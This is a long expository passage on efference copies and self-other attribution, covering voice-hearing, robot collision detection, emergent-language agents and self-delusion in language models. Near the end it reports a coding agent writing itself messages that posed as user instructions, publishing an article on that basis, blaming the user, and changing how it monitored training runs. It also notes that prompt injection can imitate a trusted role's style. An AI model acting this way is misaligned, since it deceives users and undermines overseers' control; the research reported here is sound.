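The theory requires patients to be producing inner speech when they hear a voice. Rapin, Dohen and colleagues (2014), in *An EMG study of the lip muscles during covert auditory verbal hallucinations*, looked for signs of it in the lip muscles. Eleven patients pressed a button whenever they heard a voice. The researchers discarded episodes with audible whispering or visible lip movement. In the remaining episodes, a muscle of the lower lip was more active than at rest. A forearm muscle showed no such increase, so the patients had not simply tensed up.

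This supports the theory, but results from earlier experiments conflict with it. Rapin and colleagues describe one with 19 hallucinating patients that found no link between voices and activity in the speech muscles. Even a reliable link would not prove that the muscle activity produced the voice, because some patients may have silently answered their voices, despite instructions not to, or repeated what they heard.

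### From a mismatch to a sense of agency

The sense of agency is the feeling of causing one's own actions. Voice-hearing has become a test case for the comparator account of this feeling, which the neuropsychologist Chris Frith developed and which consists of four claims:

1. The brain predicts the results of its own actions, including inner speech.
2. It compares these predictions with the actual results.
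3. When they match, the person feels that the action was their own.
4. When they do not match, the action feels as if someone else caused it.

The imagined-syllable experiments moderately support the claim that the brain predicts inner speech. However, participants imagined one chosen syllable on cue, and much everyday inner speech is neither planned nor timed. Rapin and colleagues note that researchers still dispute whether inner speech counts as an action.

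It is harder to see what the brain could compare the prediction with during ordinary inner speech, which produces no sound. In the experiments, headphones supplied one. If the brain predicted a sound at the ear, every silent word would cause a mismatch, and all verbal thought would feel alien. The brain would have to compare the prediction with internal activity that inner speech itself causes. *Corollary Discharge Provides the Sensory Content of Inner Speech* proposes that the predicted sound is what people experience as their inner voice. If so, there would be no separate result to check the prediction against, and losing the signal should make the inner voice fade rather than sound like someone else's.

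The claim that a match creates the feeling of agency has drawn the most criticism. People who used a joystick to press on their own finger knew they were causing the force, even though it did not feel weaker. *Feedback of action outcome retrospectively influences sense of agency* describes experiments in which a cue made people think of an event beforehand, and they then felt they had caused it without any motor signal. *The Sense of Agency during Continuous Action* reports that people's feeling of control depended more on how well they performed than on how closely the feedback followed their actions.

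*Goals rather than predictions determine the sense of agency* argues that comparing the result with the person's goal is enough to explain agency, without a forward model. Most experiments cannot separate goals from predictions because the two usually coincide. They differ when people foresee their own mistakes. For example, someone who throws a ball badly may predict a miss as soon as the ball leaves their hand, so the miss matches the prediction but not the goal.

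The neurologist Matthis Synofzik and the philosophers Gottfried Vosgerau and Albert Newen proposed a two-step account that keeps prediction but gives it a smaller role. According to *Working Memory as a Candidate Mechanism*, the brain first forms a feeling of agency from several cues, including prediction errors, sensory feedback and how easily the person chose the action, and gives more weight to the more reliable cues. The person then makes a judgement of agency, which also depends on beliefs, context and general knowledge. According to *Sense of external agency is sustained by multisensory functional integration*, this judgement assigns an action to oneself or to somebody else.

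*A Predictive Processing Model of Perception and Action for Self-Other Distinction* cites evidence that prior beliefs have more influence when predictive cues are absent. A failed prediction could then contribute to voice-hearing without causing it on its own, which could explain why some patients with abnormal suppression hear no voices. But the two-step account is harder to refute, because researchers can adjust the weight of each cue to fit almost any result unless they measure the weights independently.

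### Why another agent, and not just surprise

A mismatch need not make an action feel like someone else's, even if a match makes it feel like one's own. A slip of the tongue doesn't sound as intended, yet speakers rarely think that another person said it. They are surprised and correct themselves.

Behroozmand and Larson discuss experiments that shifted the pitch of a voice partway through an utterance. The brain responded more strongly to the shifts when people were speaking than when they were listening, and this increase was greater for shifts of one or two semitones than for five. Behroozmand and Larson suggest that the brain treats a small shift as an error in its own voice and a large one as an outside sound. The size of the mismatch could therefore help separate a person's own errors from outside sounds, but an outside sound need not come from an agent. For example, people don't usually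 hear a speaker in thunder, even though it is also unpredicted.

Rapin and colleagues describe two ways to fill this gap. Jones and Fernyhough propose that the person lacks the emotion of having authored the thought. This explains why the words do not feel like one's own, but not why they seem to belong to someone in particular. Seal, Aleman and McGuire propose that patients also have a bias towards attributing events to others. This explains why the words seem to come from another agent, but the explanation then depends largely on the bias, and the failed prediction only triggers it.

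When a sensation does not feel self-produced, people may attribute it to another agent more readily if it is speech. Nearly all the words that people hear but did not say come from another person, so words that do not feel like one's own suggest another speaker, while an unexpected itch does not suggest another person. This inference is reasonable given ordinary experience and does not require a special bias.

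The comparator account still has to explain why patients don't hear voices more often. Whitford and colleagues cite an estimate that most people spend at least a quarter of their lives in inner speech. If the corollary discharge had failed permanently, patients should hear nearly all of this as voices, yet they recognise many of their thoughts as their own. The failure would have to be intermittent or affect only some kinds of inner speech, but the experiments so far measure averages over many trials.

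*A review of functional and structural neuroimaging studies* lists an overexcitable auditory cortex and intrusive memories as other explanations for voices. Intrusive memories could more directly explain why a voice has a recognisable identity, since remembered speech is often already in someone else's voice. Different patients may also hear voices for different reasons. Whitford and colleagues had too few participants to compare types of voices, but they suspect the inner-speech explanation fits best when patients hear their own thoughts spoken aloud.

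## Robots and artificial agents that keep a copy of their commands

Engineers write a robot's forward model themselves and can check every term, whereas researchers have to infer the one in a person's brain from ratings and brain waves. Many robot arms use a forward model to detect collisions without touch sensors. The controller uses the torque (turning force) it has commanded at each joint to predict how the arm should move, and attributes any deviation from that prediction to an outside force. *Robot Collisions* (Haddadin, De Luca and Albu-Schäffer, 2017) reviews these methods, some of which run in commercial arms designed to work next to people.

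### One joint

Take a single joint with an inertia of 2 kg m², which means that a torque of 2 newton metres (N m) speeds it up by 1 radian per second every second. The controller commands 10 N m, friction takes up 2, and gravity plays no part. The predicted acceleration is

(10 − 2) / 2 = 4 rad/s²

If the measured acceleration is only 2.5 rad/s², the net torque must be 2 × 2.5 = 5 N m instead of 8, which implies an outside torque of 5 − 8 = −3 N m. The minus sign means that this torque opposes the movement.

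This conclusion is only as reliable as the friction estimate. If friction is actually 5 N m, the joint accelerates at (10 − 5) / 2 = 2.5 rad/s² with nobody touching it, and the controller still calculates an outside torque of −3 N m. Such errors are common because friction changes with load, temperature and time.

### The momentum observer

Most arms measure the positions of their joints, not their acceleration. Calculating acceleration from position amplifies the noise in the measurements, so Haddadin and colleagues recommend tracking momentum instead, which requires only position and velocity. Their momentum observer computes

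*R*(*t*) = *K* [ *P*(*t*) − *P*(0) − ∫₀ᵗ (*τ* − *β* + *R*) d*t′* ]

- *R* is the residual, a running estimate of the outside torque.
- *P*(*t*) is the momentum at time *t*, the joint's inertia times its measured velocity, and *P*(0) is the momentum at the start.
- *τ* is the commanded torque.
- *β* is the torque that the model attributes to gravity, friction and the arm's own motion.
- *K* is the gain, a positive number that sets how fast *R* responds.
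- The integral adds up the bracketed torques from the start to time *t*, with *t′* marking each moment in between.

For an arm with several joints, *R*, *P*, *τ* and *β* each have one value per joint, and the inertia becomes a matrix because the joints affect one another.

The integral is the momentum the joint should have gained. It includes *R*, so once *R* equals the true outside torque *τ*ₑₓₜ, predicted and actual momentum grow at the same rate and *R* stops changing. With an exact model, *R* changes at the rate *K*(*τ*ₑₓₜ − *R*). For the joint above and a gain *K* of 50 per second, *R* reaches −1.9 N m after 20 milliseconds and −2.85 N m after 60.

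A higher gain would shorten this delay but also amplify noise. In simulations by Haddadin and colleagues, almost immediate detection required a gain of at least 500 per second. On their real arm, noise and model errors limited the gain to between 25 and 75 per second.

### Thresholds and reaction times

Because the model is never exact, *R* is rarely zero even when nothing touches the arm. Engineers therefore record the residual during a long period of contact-free movement and set the threshold at its largest value plus a margin. Haddadin and colleagues set theirs at 5 percent of each joint's maximum torque, or 9 N m at the strongest joints and 1.75 N m at the weakest, and had no false alarms anywhere in the arm's workspace. The push of 3 N m would trigger an alarm at a wrist joint, after about 18 milliseconds with a gain of 50, but never at the shoulder.

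Harder impacts cross the threshold sooner. When the arm hit a crash-test dummy's head at 2 metres per second, the alarm came about 5 milliseconds into a contact that lasted only about 10 milliseconds, too short for the motors to reverse. Softer parts of the body leave more time to react. In *Collision Detection and Reaction* (Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and colleagues, 2008), the arm hit a volunteer's chest at 0.7 metres per second, and the controller detected the contact in about 14 milliseconds. The force stayed below about 75 newtons and fell to zero within 100 milliseconds.

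In the 2008 experiments, filtering out slow changes in the residual also halved the threshold, from 10 to 5 percent of maximum torque. This works because model errors usually change slowly, while collisions are abrupt. But the filtered signal also misses a slow, steady push, so the controller needs a second, unfiltered estimate to detect one.

The momentum observer itself causes part of the delay. Mohammad, Piosik and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Contact Detection via Fusion of Joint and Inertial Sensors*, added a cheap motion sensor to a robot to estimate acceleration more directly. They detected collisions and clamping in 3 to 39 milliseconds, up to 50 percent faster than with a momentum observer.

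### Push, fault or bad model

Collision detection grew out of fault detection, the branch of control engineering concerned with finding broken parts. Engineers first used the momentum residual to find failing motors, then realised that a collision has the same effect on the equations as a motor delivering the wrong torque. In a simulation from De Luca's lecture *Detection and isolation of robot actuation faults (and collisions)*, two motors cut out at overlapping times. The faults were hard to see in the joint positions, but the residuals reproduced the missing torque of each motor.

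The shared equation also means that one residual fits many causes. Each of the following produces the reading of 2.5 rad/s² in the example.

| What happened | Measured acceleration | How an engineer could recognise it |
|---|---|---|
| Someone pushes back with 3 N m | (10 − 2 − 3) / 2 = 2.5 | It starts and stops with the contact |
| Friction is 5 N m, not 2 | (10 − 5) / 2 = 2.5 | It recurs on every movement and reverses when the joint reverses |
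| The motor delivers only 7 N m | (7 − 2) / 2 = 2.5 | A torque sensor at the joint reads less than the command |
| A load raises the inertia to 3.2 kg m² | (10 − 2) / 3.2 = 2.5 | It disappears at constant speed |
| A faulty sensor reads too low | 2.5, though the true value is 4 | A second sensor disagrees |

These signs come from other sensors, other movements or other joints, not from the residual at a single moment. For example, a push on the fourth link of an arm can affect the first four joints but not those further out. When a person blocked an arm at its fourth link, the residuals crossed their thresholds at joints 2 and 4 only, and Haddadin and colleagues' method correctly identified the link.

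A torque sensor between the gears and the arm removes most of the friction problem, because it measures the torque that gets past the motor's friction. The controller then bases its prediction on a measurement of what the command achieved instead of on a copy of the command.

According to De Luca, residuals from an arm with *n* joints let engineers detect and tell apart at most *n* faults that may occur together. A two-joint arm with two motors and a two-part force sensor has four possible faults, so engineers can tell them apart only by assuming that no two happen at once.

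### Testing errors against their expected spread

Some predictions are more reliable than others, so many fault detectors divide each prediction error by its expected spread rather than comparing the raw error with a fixed threshold. A Kalman filter already computes this spread to weight its predictions against new measurements. If the prediction has a standard deviation of 0.8 and the sensor 0.6, and their errors are independent, the expected spread is √(0.8² + 0.6²) = 1. An error of −3 is then three standard deviations from zero, whereas with a spread of 3 it would be only one, which is unremarkable.

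Even a three-standard-deviation limit gives many false alarms when a controller checks it often. If the errors follow a normal distribution, 0.27 percent of them exceed the limit by chance, which is two or three a second at 1,000 checks a second. Engineers reduce these alarms by requiring the error to persist. In one of De Luca's experiments, in which a motor lost only 10 percent of its power, the residual had to stay above its threshold for 20 milliseconds before the system declared a fault. This requirement does not help when the model is wrong, because the errors it causes also persist. De Luca notes that engineers have treated unmodelled friction as a "permanent fault" and used the residual to estimate and compensate for it.

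### Learning what movement without contact looks like

Cheap robot arms often have no torque sensors and no accurate model of their friction. In *CoPRE*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network on recordings of movement without contact to predict the torque readings of such arms. The network needs no examples of collisions, because any reading it fails to predict counts as a possible contact.

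Unlike the output of a fixed equation, a learned network's prediction can follow a contact, which shrinks the residual. This can happen if the network receives the arm's recent positions, speeds and torques as input, because contact changes them. Zhu and colleagues therefore give the network all commands up to the present but withhold the three most recent measurements. This protection is partial, because a contact that lasts longer than three steps also affects the older measurements. The team also gives less weight to joints whose residuals vary a lot without contact.

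They had two robot arms each push stacks of books 45 times. On one arm, they set the threshold so that no false alarm occurred in the calibration recordings. Their method detected 74.1 percent of the contacts, while an existing neural predictor and a conventional physical model detected none. On the other arm, they allowed alarms during 1 percent of contact-free time. Their method detected 82.2 percent of the contacts, compared with 16.3 percent for the neural predictor and 42.2 percent for the physical model. Some of this advantage on the second arm may come from a lower effective threshold. In new recordings of the pushing movement without books, their method was in alarm 1.37 percent of the time, compared with 0.80 percent for the physical model and 0.37 percent for the neural predictor.

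### Robots that model their own bodies

Other robots learn a model of their whole body and use the model's errors to detect damage. *Fast Damage Recovery in Robotics with the T-Resilience Algorithm* (2013) describes an early example, a four-legged robot that Josh Bongard and colleagues built in 2006. When its self-model did not match its measurements, the robot tried selected movements and searched for the model that best predicted their results. After losing a leg, it found a new way to walk.

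Later robots learned such models from camera images. In *Full-Body Visual Self-Modeling of Robot Morphologies* (2021), the robot compares its current prediction error with the error it had when intact, and a large gap indicates damage. It then searches for the joint angles that best explain its present shape, to help identify what has changed. In *Egocentric Visual Self-Modeling for Autonomous Robot Dynamics Prediction and Adaptation* (2022), researchers replaced a walking robot's right hind leg with a damaged one. The robot retrained its self-model until its predictions matched the motion that a second network estimated from the camera. *Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves* (2023) reports a similar recovery in an arm with a bent part.

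*Damage Adaptation in Seconds for Architected Materials* (2026) contrasts self-models with methods that adjust the robot's behaviour without first identifying what has changed. Those methods often assume that the damaged robot still resembles the simulation of the intact one, while a self-model can handle very large changes.

These experiments show that robots can detect a changed body and adapt to it. Distinguishing damage from outside interference is harder, because someone holding a robot's leg could cause much the same error as a broken motor. Retraining would then make matters worse, because the robot would learn the grip as part of its own body and the error would disappear, just as the electric fish learned to cancel a pulse from the experimenters' equipment.

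### A copy of the action as a training label

Machine-learning researchers have also used the term efference copy for a different purpose. In *Self-Supervised Learning Through Efference Copies*, Scherr, Guo and Moraitis (2022) treated changes to an image, such as cropping or mirroring, as actions. Their network saw the image before and after the change and had to identify the action, with a copy of the action as the correct answer. This slightly improved the features the network learned, raising accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, from 91.5 percent with a common earlier method to between 92.0 and 92.6 percent. The network used the copy only as a training label, not to separate its own effects from outside ones.

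### Agents that check their own messages

Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI*, studied agents that learned to make this comparison without a built-in comparator. Pairs of small neural networks played a cooperative game. Each network had a private state with three possible values, which it saw only at the start, and had to choose actions that depended on both its own state and its partner's. At each of ten steps, an agent could send one of six symbols with no preset meaning or stay silent, and sending a symbol carried a small penalty. The agents had to invent a code, and each pair's was different.

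Each agent also received an echo of its own last message. A quarter of the time, noise replaced the message with a random symbol. The forward model is trivial, since the expected echo is the message the agent chose. Wu and Xiao measured how much more often an agent spoke again after a corrupted echo than after a clean one. The difference averaged 11.8 percentage points and was positive in all ten training runs, while the partner's rate of speaking hardly changed.

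Wu and Xiao argue that the agents compare the echo with a stored intention. A simple classifier could read the intended symbol from an agent's internal state with 1.000 accuracy, but the symbol actually sent with only 0.747. This gap is weaker evidence than it seems, because the network computes its state before noise randomly replaces some symbols. The state therefore cannot contain the replacements, and a classifier that always guessed the intended symbol would identify the sent one about three quarters of the time. The intended symbol also had to be readable, because a single layer of the network produces the message from that state.

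The control experiments are more convincing. Wu and Xiao trained more agents with different kinds of feedback, then forced a mismatch in one feedback symbol and measured how the probability of speaking changed at the next step.

| Feedback during training | Agent's own symbol changed | Partner's symbol changed |
|---|---|---|
| Echo of the agent's own message | +0.231 | −0.001 |
| No echo | 0.000 | −0.003 |
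| The agent's own symbol from another game | 0.000 | +0.001 |
| Both agents' symbols, unlabelled and in random order | +0.235 | +0.070 |

Agents that received their own symbols from unrelated games learned to ignore them, so an extra input alone does not produce the response. When agents received both symbols without labels, they responded much more strongly to a change in their own symbol than to a change in the other, so they had learned which one was theirs.

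After a forced mismatch at the third step, the sender's next message was also useful, making the partner 7.9 percentage points more accurate about the sender's state than an unrelated symbol did. But with ordinary noise, agents often spoke again after a corrupted echo in only three of the ten runs. They did so about 9.5 percent of the time in five runs and hardly ever in the other two. Agents trained without an echo communicated almost as well overall, so the check added little to their success in the game.

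Wu and Xiao describe the mechanism as a comparator of the efference-copy type and do not claim that the agents are conscious. The mechanism has the same ambiguity as the robot's residual, since the agents responded equally whether the experimenters had changed the message itself or only its echo. The partner needs a correction only if the message itself was changed, because otherwise it has already received the right symbol.

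The comparison also works only if the agent's intention is intact. The experimenters changed messages and echoes after the agent had chosen what to send. If someone altered the agent's internal state before that choice, the agent would send the altered message, receive a matching echo and have no mismatch to detect.

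## Sequence models that take their own output as evidence

A language model predicts each token partly from its own earlier output. It has learned from human writing to draw conclusions from text, because people often write about things they know. Suppose a model doesn't know who wrote a research paper and guesses Maxwell. In its training text, a sentence naming the author usually came from someone who had seen the paper. If the model processes its own sentence in the same way, it takes its guess as evidence and treats Maxwell as the author in the rest of the answer. Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues use this example in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) to explain why models sometimes persist with facts they have invented.

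Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) call it self-delusion when a sequence model treats its own output as evidence. In *Shaking the foundations*, they argue that text by an informed author is evidence about the world, while a model's own guess contains nothing the model did not already have.

### Observing an action or choosing it

*Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch et al., 2022) explains the difference between observing an event and causing it with the example of a lawn sprinkler whose use depends on the season. Someone who sees the sprinkler running can infer something about the time of year, but someone who switched it on can't infer the season from the fact that it is running. Using an observed event as evidence is called conditioning on it, and causing the event is called an intervention, written do(...). An intervention gives no evidence about the event's usual causes, but the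 event still has its usual effects, so the pavement gets slippery either way.

Ortega and colleagues apply this to a game with two closed boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. The prize is equally likely to be in either box. A model learns from records of an expert who knew something about where the prize was. The records show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew. In the original game, the expert always opens the prize box. Suppose instead that the expert opens it 90 percent of the time.

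Let *θ* be the box with the prize, *a* the box opened and *o* the result. The two ways of predicting the result are

conditioning: *P*(*o* | *a*) = Σ *P*(*o* | *θ*, *a*) *P*(*θ* | *a*)

intervening: *P*(*o* | do(*a*)) = Σ *P*(*o* | *θ*, *a*) *P*(*θ*)

where each sum runs over the two possible values of *θ*. The formulas differ only in the last term. Conditioning uses the probability of each arrangement given the choice of box, and intervening uses the probability before anyone chose.

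If the expert opens box 1, the probability that the prize is there is

(0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.9

so conditioning correctly predicts a win with 90 percent probability. Now the model plays. The records give it no reason to prefer either box, so it picks one at random. If it conditions on its own pick as though the expert had made it, it again predicts a win with 90 percent probability, whichever box it picked. The right figure is 50 percent, which the second formula gives.

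Douglas and colleagues point out that a larger model or more records of the same kind would not help, because the model has already learned the expert's behaviour perfectly. The error arises because the expert had information the model lacks. If the model could see where the prize was, the two formulas would agree. Ortega and colleagues therefore expect little harm where the rest of the text already reveals what its author knew.

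### When failure does not correct the error

In the two-box game, opening the box removes the uncertainty. Over repeated choices, a model's own actions can count for more as evidence than their results. Ortega and colleagues show this with a choice between five slot machines. The best one pays out 75 percent of the time and the others 25 percent. The expert picks the best machine 60 percent of the time and each of the others 10 percent.

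A model that treats its own pick of a machine as evidence multiplies the odds that this machine is the best, compared with any other, by 0.6 / 0.1 = 6. If the machine then pays nothing, the odds are divided by three (0.25 / 0.75 = 1/3). Each losing pick therefore doubles the model's odds that the machine is the best.

| Losses in a row on one machine | Probability that it is the best, own picks counted as evidence | Own picks treated as interventions |
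|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 33% | 7.7% |
| 2 | 50% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 67% | 0.9% |

Ortega and colleagues simulated three runs of 20 rounds with each method. With conditioning, two of the three runs settled on a wrong machine. One of them used the same bad machine in 19 of the 20 rounds, although it paid out only five times. With intervening, all three runs tried more machines at first, and they chose the best one in 14 of their last 15 rounds combined.

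### A mark for self-produced tokens

The remedy that Ortega and colleagues propose is to use different training signals for observed and self-produced tokens. For observed tokens, training works as usual: the model makes a prediction, sees the actual token, and training raises the probability of that token. They call this factual teaching. For the model's own actions they propose counterfactual teaching, which has four steps:

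1. The model predicts what the expert would do and samples its own action from that prediction.
2. The model's action goes into the history, whether or not it was a good one.
3. The expert, who knows the hidden fact, reveals what they would have done at that point.
4. Training raises the probability that the model gave to the expert's action, then discards that action.

In the two-box game, the history would now contain the model's random picks, which are right half the time. A model trained to predict the contents of the chosen box after such picks would learn the correct probability of a prize, 50 percent.

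Ortega and colleagues compare marking a model's own tokens with the brain's copy of a motor command. The mark is a corollary discharge but not an efference copy, because it doesn't subtract the token from the history. The model can still predict the token's consequences. The mark only stops the model from treating the token as evidence of what its author knew.

Ortega and colleagues suggest treating a token and its self-produced version as different symbols. In a conversation, either party could write any word, so the model would have to learn to process each token in both forms. With two possible symbols, there are 8 histories of length three, or 64 if each symbol is also marked as self-produced or not.

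Counterfactual teaching also requires an expert who is available throughout training, because recordings are not enough. Once the model makes a different choice from the recorded one, the recording no longer shows what would have happened next. Another recording that begins with the model's choice may come from a game with the prize in a different place. In 2021, Ortega and colleagues described learning from recordings alone as an open problem.

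### The padlock experiment

Douglas and colleagues tested a remedy in which the later training uses the model's own output and needs no expert. Their game used a padlock with 15 switches, which started in random positions. The correct positions of the first ten were the same in every game, but those of the last five varied. A small model learned from records of experts who knew the whole code and always opened the lock within 15 moves.

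The model could learn the first ten positions but had to guess the last five. In the records, whenever an expert flipped one of the last five switches, the move was correct, so the model learned to expect success after such moves, including its own. Douglas and colleagues then had the model play, labelled the games in which it missed the code as failures, and trained it further on these games.

| Training | Delusion measure | Share of codes found |
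|---|---|---|
| Expert games only | 1.3863 | 16.3% |
| Expert games, then the model's own games | 0.1773 | 17.1% |
| Random play only | Not reported | 0.05% |

The delusion measure, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, is how far the model's probabilities for the lock opening were from the true ones, with zero a perfect match. A model that gave a probability of 25 percent to something certain would score 1.386, and one that gave it 84 percent would score 0.177. The further training removed most of the false confidence, but the model found the code barely more often, which is unsurprising because the last five positions were still hidden.

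The experiment does not show that the model learned to tell its own moves from an expert's. The further training contained only the model's moves, so the model may have learned to discount all moves, including an expert's. Discounting everyone's words would be a mistake in a conversation, because the user's words are still evidence.

Training on its own games can also correct a model's implicit prediction of how it will play later. In a card game that Douglas and colleagues describe, choosing diamonds three times in a row always wins, while opening with a heart wins half the time. A model that has learned from random players opens with a heart two thirds of the time when asked to imitate winners, because most random players who open with a diamond don't choose diamonds on both later turns, although the model itself would. In noughts and crosses against a random opponent, two rounds of training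 on its own games raised such a model's average score when it moved first from 0.71 to 0.83, with a win worth 1 and a draw one half.

### Agents trained by reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts by rewarding the successful ones. Douglas and colleagues argue that this should reduce self-delusion, and newer evidence suggests that it helps but does not fully solve the problem.

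In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words. Each turn named one word, and the model had to add its number to a running total. The researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with histories containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. An answer counted as correct if it followed from the previous total, even a wrong one, so inherited errors did not themselves count against the model.

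The models made more new errors when the history contained more errors. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect after an error-free history, but they also got worse as the errors increased. The hidden fact here is the author's competence. Wrong sums usually come from someone who is bad at arithmetic, so a model that predicts likely text will continue with more wrong sums.

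Qwen3 models in thinking mode, which had learned through reinforcement learning to reason before answering, were unaffected even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have shifted the models from continuing the text towards getting the task right, or that removing earlier reasoning from the history may have weakened the history's influence. The models' reasoning did not refer back to their earlier answers, so they may have avoided the error by ignoring their own output.

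Results are less favourable in more realistic conversations. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from 2025, continue 150 real conversations. Another model judged that GPT-5.2 had wrongly carried something over from an earlier reply in 104 of 729 turns (14.3 percent). In one example, a user switched data-analysis methods, but the new code kept a setting that belonged to the old method. The category closest to self-delusion, in which the model repeats a false fact from an earlier reply as true, accounted for 27 turns.

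When Huang and colleagues replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length, all 96 flagged cases in the three main categories disappeared. This suggests the content of the replies caused the errors, not the length of the conversation. But they regenerated only the flagged turns, and some of those errors might have disappeared on a second attempt anyway. The earlier replies also came from the ChatGPT models that the users had originally talked to, so GPT-5.2 was relying on text that was labeled as its own but that it had not written.

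Agents face the same problem when they act over many steps. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and estimated that between 20 and 48 percent resembled the effect they had found, though they acknowledge such judgements are subjective. *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents* (2026) argues that when a modular agent confuses what follows an action with what the action causes, errors can spread from one module to others.

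*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers added a sentence to a model's reasoning that called its second-choice move the correct one. The sentence mentioned another look at the grid, although no such look had taken place. In the 201 cases analysed, the model switched every time if it had given its eventual choice a probability below 70 percent, and 62.5 percent of the time if that probability was at least 95 percent.

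Some reliance on earlier output is still useful. The formulas of Ortega and colleagues describe a system that has already drawn every conclusion its input allows, but a real model does a limited amount of computation for each token and can avoid repeating work by writing down intermediate results. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), Qwen3 models kept a simple count by writing the number down and reading it back at every step. A model should discount its earlier guesses about hidden facts but use the results it has worked out, and marking text as its own is not enough to distinguish the two.

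### Role labels as marks of authorship

Present systems mark authorship mainly with turn markers, or role labels, which also identify output from tools such as search engines. What a model learns from these labels depends on its training. If people write the example replies, the model's label appears above text by informed authors. In reinforcement learning, the same label appears above the model's own attempts, including its mistakes.

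Tsui (2025) tested the label's influence in *Self-Correction Bench* by placing the same error, such as 1 + 1 = 3, in either the user's turn or the model's. Tsui defines the blind spot as the proportion of corrections lost when the error moves to the model's turn. For example, a model that reached the right answer 80 percent of the time when the error was in the user's turn and 20 percent when it was in the model's would have a blind spot of 1 − 20/80, or 75 percent. The blind spot averaged 64.5 percent across 14 models without reasoning training.

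The models were evidently able to correct these errors, because adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3 percent. In reasoning models, the blind spot was small or negative. Tsui attributes the difference to training data. In common sets of example replies, the median reply contained no words such as "Wait" or "However", while in two large sets written by reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170.

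Ortega and colleagues' argument implies that a model should give its own unsupported statements less weight than a user's. In Tsui's tests, the models without reasoning training did the reverse, questioning errors presented as the user's and accepting the same errors when they were presented as the model's own. The effect may be smaller in ordinary use, because Tsui inserted the errors. When Tsui presented models with errors they had made themselves, as if a user had written them, the models caught only 4.3 to 10.8 percent.

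The label also affects the model's activations. In two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, Tsui averaged the difference in activations between errors placed in the user's turn and the same errors placed in the model's own turn. Shifting the activations towards the user-turn condition made the models correct more of the errors in their own turns, although the text stayed the same.

Models do not track these labels reliably. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) used probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations, to measure which role a text seemed to have. Text in the style of a model's reply still registered as 85 to 98 percent the model's own when labeled as tool output. Attackers can exploit this by imitating the style of a more trusted role.

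At other times, models accept a false label. When Huang and colleagues replaced earlier replies with filler, GPT-5.2 in one case apologised for having written garbage. Authorship labels also affect how models judge quality. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), all ten models tested gave text higher scores when it was labelled as their own than when it was labelled as another author's. Neither result shows whether models can recognise their own words without such labels.

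Some users have also seen a model attribute its own words to them. In *The worst bug I've seen so far in Claude Code*, Dwyer describes asking Anthropic's coding agent to list the worst typos in a draft article. The agent listed five, then wrote itself a message that called them intentional and told it to publish the article, and it did so. When Dwyer objected, the agent replied that Dwyer had written the message. Young, a user of the forum LessWrong, reports that the same agent wrote messages with headers that made them look as if a human had sent them while it was monitoring training runs unattended. Some of these messages asked it to change how it monitored the runs, and it complied.

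These individual reports do not establish the cause, though a model that judges authorship by style could make this mistake. Dwyer (2026) argues in *Claude mixes up who said what* that the mistake differs both from inventing facts and from a lack of limits on what an agent may do. A message that seems to come from the user can authorise an action, which an ordinary false statement cannot. The software that runs a model can keep an exact record of the tokens the model sampled, so it could check a supposed user message against that record before letting the agent act.

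## Language models asked whether they wrote their own words

A model has no access to such a record unless the software provides it. If someone asks whether it wrote a passage, it can only go by the text and its own activations. Researchers have tested this by inserting words into a model's turn and asking whether it wrote them. Some models can tell inserted words from their own more often than chance, but their answers also depend on whether the words are harmful, successful or oddly formatted.

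### What a model could go by

Suppose a model reads the sentence "The old clock on the wall ticked loudly" and is asked to name the word that comes to mind. Someone fills in "bread" as the model's reply, then asks the model whether it meant to say that.

The model could check a word against its stored intentions. By the end of the request, it has computed which words are likely to come next, and it can still access those activations later. If they favoured "time", then "bread" doesn't match them.

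The model could instead go back to the sentence and work out what it would say now. This will usually give the same verdict, but it doesn't use any trace of what the model was about to say at the time.

Or it could judge by style, looking for wording, formatting or opinions unlike its own. This doesn't require predicting any particular word, and a person who knew the model's style could do it too.

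Stored intentions and recomputing both depend on the probability the model assigns to the words. Suppose the model would choose each token with probability 0.2 and another writer would choose it with probability 0.5. The likelihood ratio for each token is the model's probability divided by the other writer's, or 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4. The ratios for successive tokens multiply, so ten tokens give 0.4¹⁰, or about 0.0001. If the model and the other writer seemed equally likely to have written the text at the start, the probability that the model wrote it is 0.4 / 1.4, or 29 percent, after one token and about 0.01 percent after ten.

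In practice the model doesn't have the other writer's probabilities. A probability of 0.2 alone doesn't suggest that someone else wrote a token, because a model that samples its tokens often picks ones with that probability. Many tokens also provide no evidence, because any writer would have chosen them. Identifying the writer of real text may therefore take many more than ten tokens.

### "Did you mean to say that?"

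In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025), a researcher at Anthropic, tested whether models use stored intentions. He gave the company's Claude models a sentence and asked what word it brought to mind, but filled in a random word as the model's reply. He then asked, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" The models typically said it was an accident.

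Lindsey then used concept injection to give the model something like an intention to say the word. Lindsey took a vector for "bread" from the model's activations just before it answered a request to talk about bread, and added it to the activations for the sentence before the inserted reply. With the vector added, Claude Opus 4.1 claimed more often that it had meant to say the word, and sometimes invented a reason why bread had come to mind.

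The experiment used 50 random pairs of sentence and word, and another model judged whether each answer disowned the word. Lindsey compared injecting the matching word's vector with injecting nothing and with injecting an unrelated word's vector, to check that the effect did not come from disturbing the activations in general. Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the largest effect beyond these controls, and many older models showed a smaller one.

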